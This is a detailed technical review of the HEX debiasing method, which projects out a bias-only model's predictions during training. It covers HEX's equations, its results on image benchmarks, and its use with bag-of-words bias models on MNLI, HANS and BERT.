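The regression works only if the batch contains more images (n) than classes (c). F_GᵀF_G is a c-by-c matrix whose rank cannot exceed n, so it has no inverse when there are fewer images than classes. When the two numbers are equal, the inverse may exist, but then the regression fits F_A perfectly and F_L is zero. The batch should be much larger than c, because projecting out F_G would remove, on average, a fraction c/n of each column's sum of squares even if F_G were random noise. That fraction is 4 percent for 10 classes and a batch of 256, and 97 percent for 31 classes and a batch of 32.

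For tasks with hundreds of classes, Wang and colleagues describe a variant that adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to F_GᵀF_G, so that the sum is invertible at any batch size. They set the size of this term by heteroscedastic regression, which gave HEX its name. They found this procedure slow and sensitive to noise, and recommend using a larger batch instead.

### A batch worked by hand

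Suppose a batch has four images and the model has a single output, a score that is high for images of a cat and low for other images. Texture alone gives F_G = (1, 1, −1, −1), and the joint output is F_A = (3, 1, −1, −1). The regression then has one coefficient:

F_GᵀF_A / F_GᵀF_G = (3 + 1 + 1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 6/4 = 1.5.

From texture, the regression predicts joint scores of (1.5, 1.5, −1.5, −1.5). Subtracting these from F_A leaves

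F_L = (1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

The projected vector's inner product with F_G is 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, as intended. Plain subtraction would give F_A − F_G = (2, 0, 0, 0), whose inner product with F_G is 2.

The first image keeps a high score because its joint score is higher than its texture predicts. The second image's joint score is positive but lower than its texture predicts, so its residual is negative.

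The projection also limits what the encoder can learn when texture predicts the label. Suppose the first two images in this batch show cats and the last two do not, so that texture predicts the label perfectly. The joint scores average 2 for the cats and −1 for the others. The residuals average 0.5 for both groups, and orthogonality makes the two averages equal whatever the encoder does. With many classes, if the columns of F_G can reproduce the labels exactly, no encoder can bring the usual classification loss on F_L below the loss from assigning every class equal probability. The encoder can then learn the task only from images whose texture points to the wrong label. If 0.5 percent of the training images are of this kind, a batch of 256 contains about one.

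### What the training loss leaves free

The orthogonality applies to F_L, which HEX uses in training, but the finished model predicts with F_P. Wang and colleagues do not derive how the two are related, but for a linear final layer the relation follows from their equations.

Let W_h and W_g be the final layer's weights for the encoder and the texture network, and leave out the constant term, which does not affect the conclusion. Then F_P = h(X)W_h and F_G = g(X)W_g, and F_A is their sum. Call the projection matrix M. Because M deletes F_G,

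F_L = MF_A = MF_P + MF_G = MF_P.

If we add any weighted combination of the texture scores to the encoder's output, F_P becomes F_P + F_G C for some c-by-c matrix C. M also deletes the added part, so F_L and the training loss stay exactly the same in every batch. An ordinary encoder processes the whole image, so it can learn to compute such texture scores itself.

In the worked batch, F_P = F_A − F_G = (2, 0, 0, 0). An encoder that added five times the texture score to this would output (7, 5, −5, −5), and one that subtracted five times the score would output (−3, −5, 5, 5). All three encoders give the residual (1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so they have the same loss. At test time, however, the encoder that adds the score follows texture on every image, and the one that subtracts it predicts the opposite.

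HEX thus removes the reward for using the cue but does not penalise its use. This may be enough for an encoder that starts from random weights, since nothing in the loss pushes it towards the texture scores. If an encoder already relies on texture because of pretraining or earlier fine-tuning, the loss does not directly push it to stop. The projection also removes only linear dependence, so training still rewards the encoder for learning any non-linear function of the texture scores that predicts the label. With a non-linear final layer, F_A is no longer the sum of F_P and F_G, and the equations guarantee nothing about F_P.

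Predicting with F_L would close the gap between training and testing, but the prediction for each image would then depend on the other images in its batch. Wang and colleagues tried this variant, HEX-ALL. It did not differ significantly from the standard method on their synthetic data, but it did much worse on photographs of office objects. They also tried a variant called ADV, which uses gradient reversal against the same texture network and does penalise F_P directly for containing texture information.

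### Results in the original paper

Wang and colleagues first tested HEX on images of animated faces with seven expressions. They planted a cue by placing the faces on seven backgrounds, which predicted the expression in the training and validation images but not in the test images. As they strengthened the correlation across ten versions of the data, most methods lost accuracy, while HEX and ADV stayed fairly stable. When they replaced the texture network with an ordinary one-layer network, accuracy fell faster than with any other method. The ordinary network had probably learned to recognise expressions as well as backgrounds, and the projection then removed both, so a bias-only model has to be poor at the task.

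A second test added visual patterns to handwritten digits. In the harder version, digits 0 to 4 had one pattern in training, digits 5 to 9 had another, and the test digits had a third. HEX was among the best methods, but so was the same architecture trained on F_A without the projection. The projection clearly helped with only one type of test pattern, so some of HEX's benefit may come from having a separate texture branch.

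On two standard benchmarks, HEX did about as well as methods that use more information. One benchmark consists of 1,000 digits rotated by six angles, with each angle held out in turn. HEX averaged 95.8 percent accuracy there, against 95.3 percent for the best earlier method. The comparison does not include a plain network, so it does not show how much HEX improves on one.

The other benchmark, PACS, has seven kinds of object in four styles. Models train on three styles and are tested on the fourth.

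| Test style | AlexNet | Fusion | HEX | ADV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 63.3% | 64.1% | 66.8% | 64.9% |
| Cartoon | 63.1% | 66.8% | 69.7% | 69.6% |
| Photo | 87.7% | 90.2% | 87.9% | 88.2% |
| Sketch | 54.0% | 60.1% | 56.3% | 55.5% |
| Average | 67.0% | 70.3% | 70.2% | 69.5% |

AlexNet is the plain image network HEX was built on. Fusion trains a separate AlexNet for each training style and combines them, so it needs style labels and a model about three times as large. HEX nearly matched Fusion's average without the labels or the larger model. HEX improved on AlexNet by only 2.3 points on sketches, which contain little texture or colour, compared with 6.6 points on cartoons.

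The PACS results provide little evidence about whether HEX can change an encoder. Wang and colleagues had difficulty training AlexNet with HEX directly, so they first fine-tuned it normally, then froze the lower layers and used HEX to train only the top classifier. Any texture information in the frozen layers remained there, and the improvement came from the classifier using it differently.

Results on the Office data were mixed. This dataset contains images of 31 kinds of object from Amazon listings, a webcam, and a DSLR camera. The models took precomputed features as input, SURF for the main model and co-occurrence counts for the texture network. The final layer was a single 288-by-31 weight matrix, which is the linear case analysed above.

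| Training sources | Test source | Plain model | HEX | HEX-ALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, webcam | DSLR | 40.5% | 34.3% | 21.6% |
| DSLR, webcam | Amazon | 11.2% | 14.7% | 5.5% |
| Amazon, DSLR | Webcam | 40.0% | 37.8% | 15.1% |

HEX beat the plain model in one of three settings, but Wang and colleagues read the results as favourable. They argue that the webcam and DSLR pictures have similar backgrounds, so a model that uses the background should do well when trained on one and tested on the other. It should do badly on the Amazon pictures, which have different backgrounds, and that is where HEX helped. This explanation fits the pattern, but they offered it after seeing the results and did not test it by changing the backgrounds. HEX's 2.2-point loss on webcam pictures is smaller than the standard deviation of its score over five runs, 3.4 points.

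### Three ways in which training can fail

Wang and colleagues report several problems with the method, the first being that the texture network can learn nothing useful, which reduces HEX to an ordinary classifier. Training favors this outcome because the gradient passes through the projection into the texture network. The loss rises when F_G predicts the label, since the projection then removes useful information from F_A, but the projection does little harm when F_G contains only noise.

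One remedy is to require the texture network to predict the label as well, by minimising

loss(F_L, y) + λ · loss(F_G, y).

With λ = 1, this variant made no significant difference on the synthetic data. On Office, its means and standard deviations match those of standard HEX to three decimal places. Another remedy is to train the two networks one after the other and then freeze some of the weights, but Wang and colleagues reported only joint-training results except in the PACS experiment.

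The projection also removes useful information when the texture network learns part of the task. This slightly lowers HEX's accuracy on ordinary handwritten digits, which have no planted cue.

Training can be unstable, with accuracy sometimes fluctuating sharply. Wang and colleagues therefore kept the version of the model that scored highest on validation data, and found that it generally did better than competing methods. In the test with animated faces, the validation data contained the same correlation as the training data, so choosing by validation score favours versions that use the cue. In a harder case, this might pick the wrong version.

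### Later tests on changed colour and texture

Three of the four HEX authors soon proposed another method and compared it with HEX. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) attaches small classifiers to an early layer of the network, each seeing one patch of the image, and uses gradient reversal to keep the label from being predictable from any single patch. They trained models on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and altered the colour or texture of the test images in four ways. The patch method averaged 66.3 percent accuracy, a plain network 63.9 and HEX 63.6. HEX was slightly behind the plain network on all four alterations.

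HEX did better on a new collection of 50,000 sketches covering the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, where it raised AlexNet's accuracy from 12.0 to 12.9 percent. The patch method raised it to 13.1 percent. On PACS, the patch method averaged 71.3 percent, about one point more than HEX.

*Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (Bahng, Chun and colleagues, 2019) tested HEX on a cue outside the range its texture network was meant to capture. The images showed handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with one colour assigned to each digit from 0 to 9. Between 99 and 99.9 percent of the training images had the assigned colour. The table shows accuracy on test images whose colours were unrelated to the digit. For HEX, it also shows accuracy on images that kept the training pattern, on which the plain network always scored 100 percent.

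| Training images with the assigned colour | Plain, colours unrelated | HEX, colours unrelated | HEX, training pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 10.4% | 10.8% | 71.3% |
| 99.7% | 33.4% | 16.6% | 77.7% |
| 99.5% | 72.1% | 19.7% | 80.8% |
| 99.0% | 89.1% | 24.7% | 66.6% |
| Average | 51.2% | 18.0% | 74.1% |

Bahng and colleagues attribute the result to the texture network, which treats grey-level patterns as the bias and so does not target colour. This would explain why HEX failed to help, but not why it did so much harm. When 99 percent of the images followed the pattern, the plain network had mostly learned to read digits, but HEX scored 64 points lower. The texture network may have captured information about the digits, or training may have failed, and the experiment does not show which.

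A bias-only model suited to the cue worked better. Bahng and colleagues' method, ReBias, uses a network that processes one pixel at a time before averaging, so it can detect colour but not shape. ReBias trains the main model to be statistically independent of that network. It averaged 62.7 percent on the same test, and two other methods using the same colour network averaged 57.2 and 60.2 percent. All three methods also have different training objectives from HEX, so the choice of bias-only model may not explain the whole difference.

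The HEX figures have had little independent checking. In *RC2020 Report* (2021), a team trying to reproduce the ReBias paper could not rerun the HEX comparison because HEX had no public implementation for those settings.

### Disagreement between studies of coloured digits

Three later studies used another version of the coloured-digit test, in which the digit itself is coloured: *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020), *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) and *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022). All three trained small fully connected networks and tested them on digits whose colours were unrelated to their labels. Each cell gives the plain network's accuracy, then HEX's.

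| Training digits with an unusual colour | Nam and colleagues | Lee, Kim and colleagues | Lee, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 35.3% / 41.4% | 35.2% / 30.3% | 34.6% / 24.6% |
| 1% | 50.3% / 52.0% | 52.1% / 43.7% | 49.9% / 39.8% |
| 2% | 62.3% / 62.0% | 65.9% / 56.9% | 66.8% / 50.8% |
| 5% | 77.6% / 70.4% | 82.2% / 74.6% | 81.6% / 79.6% |

At 0.5 percent, the three studies' scores for the plain network are within a point of each other, but their HEX scores range from 24.6 to 41.4 percent. HEX helped in one study and hurt in the other two. The disagreement must come from how each group implemented or tuned HEX, or from chance variation between runs, so a single comparison is weak evidence about the method. *Learning Decomposable and Debiased Representations via Attribute-Centric Information Bottlenecks* (2024) adds no new evidence about HEX because it takes its HEX scores from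 Lee, Kim and colleagues.

### A texture cue that HEX failed to remove

Colour is an unfair test for a grey-level texture network. Corrupted CIFAR-10 is closer to what HEX was designed for. Each of its object classes usually appears with one type of image damage, such as frost, blur, noise or low contrast, and most of these change the local texture or the grey levels.

HEX did worse here than on the coloured digits. When 95 percent of the training images followed the pattern, the plain network in Nam and colleagues' study scored 45.2 percent on balanced test images and HEX scored 21.7 percent. With a second set of corruptions, the scores were 41.3 and 19.3 percent. HEX also scored much lower than the plain network in Lee, Kim and colleagues' study. As they raised the share of exceptions in the training data from 0.5 to 5 percent, the plain network improved from 23.1 to 39.4 percent, but HEX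 improved only from 13.9 to 16.0 percent.

Nam and colleagues also report accuracy on the test images that go against the pattern. At the 95 percent level, HEX scored 14.1 percent on these images, and the plain network scored 39.4 percent. The other tenth of the balanced test set follows the pattern, and HEX's score on the full set implies that it classified about 91 percent of that tenth correctly. The HEX model was still classifying images largely by their corruption, and it had lost much of what the plain network had learned about the objects.

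Both parts of this outcome are consistent with the equations. If the texture network predicts the label well, the projection removes most of the signal from images that follow the pattern, leaving few images to learn the objects from. The encoder can still use the corruption, either through features that the texture network misses or through the part of F_P that does not affect the loss. Nobody has measured which of these happened or ruled out a simpler training failure.

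### Backgrounds and faces

The best later results for HEX come from more natural images. Lee, Lee and colleagues compared eight debiasing methods with a plain network. For each method, they chose the settings that gave the highest harmonic mean of accuracy on validation images that follow the cue and accuracy on those that go against it. This rule avoids favouring models that use the cue, but it requires knowing which validation images follow it.

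On Waterbirds, where most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, HEX beat the plain network at every level of correlation. When exceptions made up 1 percent of the training data, HEX scored 76.3 percent, against 64.3 percent for the plain network, and only one method did better. The gain shrank to 1.2 points with 5 percent exceptions and 0.2 points with 20 percent.

On a set of faces in which most women are young and most men are old, HEX improved age classification by 0.6 to 2.6 points when exceptions to this pattern made up at most 5 percent of the training data, and lowered it by 0.3 points when they made up 20 percent. Lee, Kim and colleagues had earlier found a drop from 56.9 to 52.8 percent on the same kind of data, but they tested only on young men and old women.

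Backgrounds differ in texture, so the Waterbirds result is expected from HEX's design. But the background is also the cue in BAR, a set of photographs of six actions, such as climbing and diving, each with a typical setting in the training data. On BAR, HEX scored 0.7 to 2.5 points below the plain network. Lee, Lee and colleagues trained their Waterbirds network from random weights and their BAR network from weights pretrained on ImageNet. A pretrained encoder may already compute texture features that HEX does not train it to drop, but the two datasets differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show whether pretraining explains the different results.

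## HEX with a bag-of-words model on natural language inference

To work on text, HEX needs a bias-only model that captures a sentence's superficial features and little else. Zhou and Bansal chose a bag-of-words model, which receives the words of a sentence without their order. They tested whether HEX with this model could reduce an MNLI classifier's reliance on two cues: contradiction words, such as "no", and high word overlap. In the same paper, they tried to remove the shortcuts from the word vectors and the training data, with less success.

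### A recurrent encoder paired with a bag of words

The main model is Zhou and Bansal's recurrent classifier, which encodes the premise and the hypothesis separately before combining the two vectors. Its encoder is a three-layer BiLSTM, which processes each sentence in both directions.

The bag-of-words model also starts from word vectors. A self-attention layer updates each word's vector using the other words in the sentence, so the vectors can reflect which words occur together. BERT and similar models add information about each word's position before this step. Zhou and Bansal left that out and averaged the updated vectors, so every ordering of the same words gives the same sentence vector. They combined the two sentence vectors as in the main model.

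The HANS sentences "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors" contain the same words, so the bag-of-words model gives them the same vector and cannot learn that they mean different things. It can still learn the overlap shortcut, because a difference near zero between the two sentence vectors indicates high overlap. It can also learn from the hypothesis vector that "no" tends to mean contradiction.

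HEX joins the two models at the final classification network, which takes both models' representations of the sentence pair. As before, training uses only the part of the joint output that the bag-of-words output cannot linearly predict, and testing uses the main model alone. Small batches are enough because there are three classes.

Zhou and Bansal also added 0.3 times the bag-of-words model's classification loss, which trains that model to predict the label. To stabilise training, they started from a normally trained model and kept its bottom layer fixed. The main model had therefore already learned the shortcuts when HEX began, and the HEX loss does not directly penalise an encoder for continuing to use them.

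### Balanced test sets and the hard part

Zhou and Bansal measured each cue on ordinary MNLI pairs and on stress tests. For the ordinary pairs, they built two balanced sets of 1,100 each.

The set for contradiction words contains 550 contradictions and 550 other pairs, all with "no", "any", "never", "anything" or "not" in the hypothesis and no negation word in the premise. More than half of the MNLI training pairs containing any of the first four words are contradictions. For "not" the share is only 45.3 percent, so the set includes pairs with "not" only if their two sentences are similar, because the bias was found to be stronger in such pairs. The development set had too few such non-contradictions, so some were moved from the training set. All the models were trained on the reduced training set, so their scores are not strictly comparable with those in other papers.

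The overlap set contains the 550 entailments and 550 non-entailments with the highest word overlap in MNLI's matched development set. Overlap is the number of words the two sentences share, divided by the number of distinct words in the pair.

Zhou and Bansal used the overlap stress test from Naik and colleagues unchanged. They extended the negation test to all five contradiction words, using phrases such as "and false is never true" and "and any true is true".

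The main measure is accuracy on the hard part of each test, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. In both tests of contradiction words, the hard pairs are those that are not contradictions. The two overlap tests measure opposite errors. The hard pairs are the non-entailments in the balanced overlap set but the entailments in the overlap stress test, because the added "and true is true" lowers the overlap and makes an entailment look like a non-entailment.

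Zhou and Bansal did not use transfer to other NLI datasets as a measure of bias, because crowdworkers' habits recur across datasets. A model that relies on a common habit could transfer well.

### Results over five runs

The table gives means and standard deviations over five runs. All rows except the first show accuracy on the hard part.

| Test | Three-layer encoder | With HEX | Two-layer encoder | With HEX |
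|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, all pairs | 69.8 ± 0.3 | 68.4 ± 0.3 | 69.8 ± 0.3 | 68.5 ± 0.5 |
| Contradiction words, balanced | 45.7 ± 2.3 | 56.3 ± 1.7 | 44.8 ± 1.7 | 54.1 ± 1.7 |
| Contradiction words, stress test | 38.7 ± 3.9 | 48.0 ± 1.4 | 40.0 ± 2.1 | 49.9 ± 1.2 |
| Word overlap, balanced | 59.4 ± 0.8 | 69.3 ± 1.5 | 58.6 ± 0.8 | 68.1 ± 0.8 |
| Word overlap, stress test | 37.6 ± 9.6 | 46.6 ± 4.6 | 40.5 ± 5.5 | 49.6 ± 4.3 |

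HEX raised hard-part accuracy by 9 to 11 points in all eight comparisons and lowered MNLI accuracy by 1.3 to 1.4 points. Most of the gains are many times larger than the variation between runs. But on the overlap stress test, the three-layer encoder's gain of 9 points is only about 1.9 times its standard error, and the two-layer encoder's gain is about 2.9 times. The improvement on that test is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

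Stress tests are prone to this kind of noise. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained several NLI models ten times each. For one recurrent model, scores on the overlap stress test varied 15.5 times as much as scores on MNLI, after they adjusted for test-set size. They traced such instability mainly to correlated predictions. When many test pairs resemble each other, as in the overlap test, where every pair ends in the same phrase, a small change in the model can flip its answers to all of them at once.

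The balanced sets have two equal halves, so the overall scores also show performance on the easy half, where the shortcut gives the right answer.

| Balanced set | Half | Ordinary training | With HEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction words | Easy | 95.3% | 88.9% |
| Contradiction words | Hard | 45.7% | 56.3% |
| Word overlap | Easy | 93.2% | 80.9% |
| Word overlap | Hard | 59.4% | 69.3% |

For contradiction words, the gain on the hard half outweighed the loss on the easy half, and overall accuracy rose from 70.5 to 72.6 percent. For overlap, the loss was larger than the gain, and overall accuracy fell from 76.3 to 75.1 percent. The model became less likely to answer "entailment" when two sentences shared many words, but no better at identifying which of those pairs were entailments. Much of the contradiction-word shortcut probably survived too, since the two halves still differed by 33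 points.

Zhou and Bansal illustrate the change with LIME, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction. In one pair, the ordinary model predicted "contradiction" almost entirely because of the word "no". After HEX, time words such as "passed" and "longer" and the appearance of "bad" in both sentences mattered more, though "no" still had a strong influence. They picked this example to show HEX correcting a mistake, so it is weak evidence of how often that happens.

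It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the projection, because Zhou and Bansal report no version that keeps the bag-of-words branch but omits the projection. A version without the projection was among the best methods in one of the earlier digit tests by Wang and colleagues. Zhou and Bansal report that gradient reversal against the bag-of-words model was less effective than HEX in preliminary experiments.

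### Removing the label from the word vectors

If "no" pushes a classifier towards "contradiction", the fault might lie in the vector for "no". Zhou and Bansal tested this idea, which they took from work on gender bias in word vectors, with an adversary that predicts the NLI label from the vector of a single word. Gradient reversal acts on both the word vectors and the sentence encoder. The loss is

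L = L_c − λ/(l_a + l_b) · L_ed,

where L_c is the classifier's loss, L_ed is the adversary's loss summed over all words, and l_a and l_b are the lengths of the two sentences.

The adversary had three versions. The first received only the word, the second received the word and the vector of the other sentence, and the third received one whole sentence. All three started from the same ordinary model, whose scores were close to average. The table shows results for λ = 1, and its last four columns give accuracy on the hard part.

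| Adversary's input | MNLI | Contradiction words, balanced | Contradiction words, stress | Overlap, balanced | Overlap, stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 70.0% | 45.3% | 37.0% | 58.5% | 40.2% |
| Word | 67.8% | 49.5% | 41.1% | 56.2% | 35.6% |
| Word and other sentence | 67.9% | 46.4% | 38.3% | 54.5% | 39.6% |
| One sentence | 67.2% | 47.3% | 37.4% | 55.5% | 29.1% |

The best version gained about four points on contradiction words, less than half as much as HEX, and lost more accuracy than HEX on MNLI. All three versions made the model worse on the hard part of both overlap tests. Other values of λ did not produce significantly larger improvements.

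Zhou and Bansal explain the overlap result by saying that the classifier finds overlap by comparing the two sentences, not from any single word. It can still do this when no word vector favours any label.

This explains the lack of improvement but not the decline. An encoder that can no longer use individual words might rely more on overlap, which would be bias substitution. The 11-point drop with the one-sentence adversary fits that explanation, since such an adversary penalises cues within a sentence but not comparisons between sentences. But scores on this stress test varied by almost as much between runs of the ordinary model. On the balanced overlap set, the same adversary lowered accuracy on the hard part by 3.0 points, about as much as it lowered accuracy on MNLI as a whole.

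### Adding examples that break the pattern

The shortcuts come from the training data, so another remedy is to add examples that contradict them. Zhou and Bansal repeated MNLI training pairs in which the shortcut fails, such as non-contradictions with "never" in the hypothesis. Separately, they made synthetic pairs by attaching the stress-test phrases to training examples and keeping the original labels. In the table, the results for each shortcut (contradiction words or overlap) come from models that received extra data on that shortcut. All figures are hard-part accuracy averaged over five runs.

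| Training data | Contradiction words, balanced | Contradiction words, stress | Overlap, balanced | Overlap, stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, MNLI only | 45.7% | 38.7% | 59.4% | 37.6% |
| + 500 repeated | 46.3% | 40.2% | 61.5% | 31.0% |
| + 50,000 repeated | 47.9% | 42.1% | 64.7% | 29.5% |
| + 500 synthetic | 45.7% | 65.8% | 61.3% | 66.2% |
| + 50,000 synthetic | 47.1% | 68.4% | 58.6% | 72.0% |
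| BERT, MNLI only | 71.2% | 41.9% | 87.0% | 6.5% |
| + 500 synthetic | 71.9% | 81.9% | 87.0% | 82.4% |

Five hundred synthetic examples raised accuracy on the contradiction-word stress test by 27 points but did not improve it on natural sentences containing the same words. The model probably learned to ignore the added phrases. Using 100 times as much synthetic data made little difference on either test. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, an earlier recurrent model needed only 100 examples to close over 90 percent of its gap on the same kinds of test.

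The contrast is clearest for BERT, whose accuracy on the hard part of the overlap stress test rose from 6.5 to 82.4 percent after data was added, while its score on the balanced overlap set stayed at 87.0. On the stress tests alone, adding data looks far better than HEX, which reached 48.0 and 46.6 percent. But HEX also improved results on natural pairs, without training on any of the stress-test phrases.

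Repeating natural pairs had a different effect. For overlap, 50,000 repeated pairs raised the balanced score by 5.3 points and lowered the stress score by 8.1. The stress score is noisy, but a trade-off is plausible because all the repeated pairs are non-entailments. Training on them could make the model predict "entailment" less often, which would improve its score on hard non-entailments and lower it on hard entailments.

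Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, found a similar asymmetry with three other debiasing methods. They trained BERT on MNLI and sorted SNLI pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. When that share was above zero but below 20 percent, BERT classified 96.7 percent of non-entailments correctly but only 55.5 percent of entailments. The three methods improved accuracy on non-entailments with complete overlap but barely changed this low-overlap bias. HEX improved results on both of Zhou and Bansal's overlap tests, which suggests that it may weaken the shortcut at both high and low overlap. However, adding a fixed phrase is an artificial way to lower overlap, and none of these studies tested HEX on natural pairs with few words in common.

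### How much knowledge of the cue HEX needs

Zhou and Bansal say their model-level methods have "no need to know the specific bias type in advance", and expect the results to extend to similar lexical biases. This is right in a limited sense, since the training procedure uses no list of contradiction words and no measure of overlap, and one bag-of-words model reduced both shortcuts. A narrower bias-only model could not do this. For example, *DBR* (2025) builds its bias-only model for MNLI from a few words in each example that are statistically associated with a label, so that model has little information about overlap.

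A bag of words is still a guess about the kind of cue in the data, as the texture network was in the original HEX paper. It is a good guess for MNLI, whose cues still affect current models. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) had two language models write new NLI pairs, some in MNLI's style and some without its best-known cues, and tested eight other language models on them. When they deleted all nouns, every model kept more of its above-chance accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs than on the others. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "not", all seven models they tested this way kept more of it on the other pairs.

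A bag-of-words model can detect both of the cues that Zhou and Bansal tested, so their experiments do not show how HEX handles cues that such a model cannot detect. The subsequence heuristic from HANS, for example, depends on word order. A bag-of-words model can detect that all the hypothesis words appear in the premise, but not that they form an unbroken run there, so HEX does not train the main model to avoid using that information.

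The tuning also used knowledge of the cues. Zhou and Bansal chose each model's training checkpoint on ordinary MNLI data but tuned all hyperparameters on stress tests built from MNLI's mismatched development set. They then reported results on stress tests built from the matched set, with the same kinds of added phrase. They did not tune on the balanced sets, but those sets test the same two cues.

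This is milder than the practice criticised in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), which found that most methods for a visual question-answering benchmark used the test set itself to select models. Still, anyone tuning HEX this way on a new dataset would first need a test for that dataset's shortcuts. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) were stricter in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, using challenge sets only for evaluation.

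A bag of words also captures much that is useful for the task. In experiments by Naik and colleagues, a bag-of-words classifier scored 63.5 percent on MNLI, compared with 70.2 percent for a BiLSTM. Part of that score comes from shortcuts, but word meanings are also legitimate evidence, since a hypothesis about cooking rarely follows from a premise about gardening. If HEX had removed everything a bag of words can predict, accuracy on MNLI would probably have fallen by much more than 1.4 points. The main model therefore seems to have kept much of this information, which the HEX loss allows, and some of what it kept may be shortcuts.

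### Why the experiments left out cross-attention models

Zhou and Bansal did not apply HEX to cross-attention models such as BERT, which process the premise and the hypothesis together. They argue that these models infer mostly through interactions between the two sentences and do not build a single rich vector for HEX to regularise. Separate encoders also made it easier to compare the remedies, because the two sentences interact only in the classifier. They left cross-attention models to future work and used BERT only in the experiments with added data.

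That choice limits the practical value of the result. BERT without debiasing scored 82.3 percent on MNLI, 14 points more than the BiLSTM with HEX. It also did better on the hard part of both balanced sets, by 15 points for contradiction words and 18 for overlap. The BiLSTM with HEX did better only on the stress tests, by 6 points for contradiction words and 40 for overlap.

BERT may still have relied on the overlap shortcut despite scoring 87.0 percent on the balanced overlap set. In the SNLI pairs that Rajaee and colleagues examined, BERT correctly classified 83.0 percent of non-entailments when at least 80 percent of the hypothesis words, but not all of them, appeared in the premise. When all of them did, its accuracy on non-entailments was 13.3 percent. Non-entailments with complete overlap are rare in MNLI. At the rate McCoy and colleagues found in the training set, a development set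 of about 10,000 pairs would contain six or seven, so nearly all of the 550 hard pairs in the balanced set must have had only partial overlap. HANS consists entirely of pairs with complete overlap, and Bhargava and colleagues used it in 2021 to test HEX on BERT.

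## HEX on BERT, tested on the HANS heuristics

Zhou and Bansal left cross-attention models to future work. Bhargava and colleagues tried HEX on such a model the following year, in a paper for a workshop on negative results. The paper covers five strategies for getting models to rely less on simple heuristics, and HEX was one of the three that failed.

Bhargava and colleagues used BERT-base, the smaller of BERT's two standard sizes, as the main model. They trained on MNLI and tested on HANS. HEX combined BERT's pooled output, a single vector for the whole sentence pair, with the output of a bias-only model, a bag-of-words model with self-attention. A bag of words can detect only one of the three HANS heuristics, lexical overlap, so the experiment could have shown whether HEX helps against cues that the bias-only model misses.

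### A collapse on MNLI

| Training of BERT-base | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.74% | 53.98% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, second training program | 84% | 69% |
| HEX, one run | 56.25% | 50.58% |

The HEX model scored about chance on HANS, but its MNLI score is more informative. It was lower than the 63.5 percent scored by the bag-of-words classifier in Naik and colleagues' experiments. It was also lower than the score of BERT-base with random starting weights, which *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) reports as 67.9 percent. The HEX model therefore lost more than the whole benefit of pretraining. With Zhou and Bansal's BiLSTM, HEX had lowered the score by 1.4 points.

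A model that gets 44 percent of MNLI wrong would probably do badly on HANS whether or not it still relied on word overlap. The experiment therefore shows that HEX failed to produce a usable classifier on this encoder. Whether a working HEX model would resist the HANS shortcuts is still unknown.

The table shows a single run, but Bhargava and colleagues also tried 14 values of the hyperparameter λ, and HEX failed with all of them. MNLI accuracy ranged from 47 to 58 percent, and HANS accuracy stayed near 50 percent for all three heuristics.

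The two ordinary baselines agree on MNLI but differ by 15 points on HANS, which makes HEX's effect hard to judge. If a HEX model had kept its MNLI accuracy and scored 60 percent on HANS, it would have looked like a success against one baseline and a failure against the other.

Zhou and Bansal published their code, but no later study appears to have repeated HEX on text, so the evidence on BERT still comes from this one set of runs.

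### Why HEX may have failed on BERT

Bhargava and colleagues suggest that BERT's final output already mostly encodes the label. If so, that output contains little else for the model to use after the projection removes what the bag of words can predict. Zhou and Bansal had left BERT out for a similar reason.

Some later evidence fits this. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Delbari and Pilehvar (2025) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and examined the last-layer vector from which BERT computes its pooled output. Three directions captured about 77 percent of the variation in this vector across MNLI and HANS pairs, and the MNLI pairs formed three clusters, one for each label. But a linear classifier could use these vectors to separate HANS pairs that BERT had confused, so the vectors contain more information than BERT's predicted label.

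The explanation also does not account for the size of the drop. A bag-of-words classifier gets over a third of MNLI pairs wrong, so projecting out its scores should leave much of the label information. In the BiLSTM, HEX was also applied just before the final classification network, to a vector trained on the same labels, and that model lost little accuracy.

Another possible cause is that HEX trains on F_L, the projected output, but predicts with F_P, the encoder's own output. BERT could therefore fit the training objective well and still predict badly. Comparing the MNLI accuracy of F_L and F_P would show whether this happened. Training may also have been unstable, a problem that Wang and colleagues reported for images.

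Even if training had worked, HEX would probably have helped unevenly, with the largest gain on the lexical-overlap part of HANS. A model that relied less on overlap might answer "entailment" less often on all three parts, but the subsequence and constituent heuristics also depend on word order, which HEX with a bag of words does not target. In the actual results, accuracy was near chance on all three parts.

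### Larger models and longer fine-tuning

Model size helped much more than HEX. In experiments by Bhargava and colleagues, RoBERTa-large scored close to 80 percent on HANS without any debiasing. Tu and colleagues found the same trend, averaging five runs per model.

| Model | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% |
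| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% |

BERT-large has about three times as many parameters as BERT-base. RoBERTa uses the same architecture as BERT but ten times as much pretraining text.

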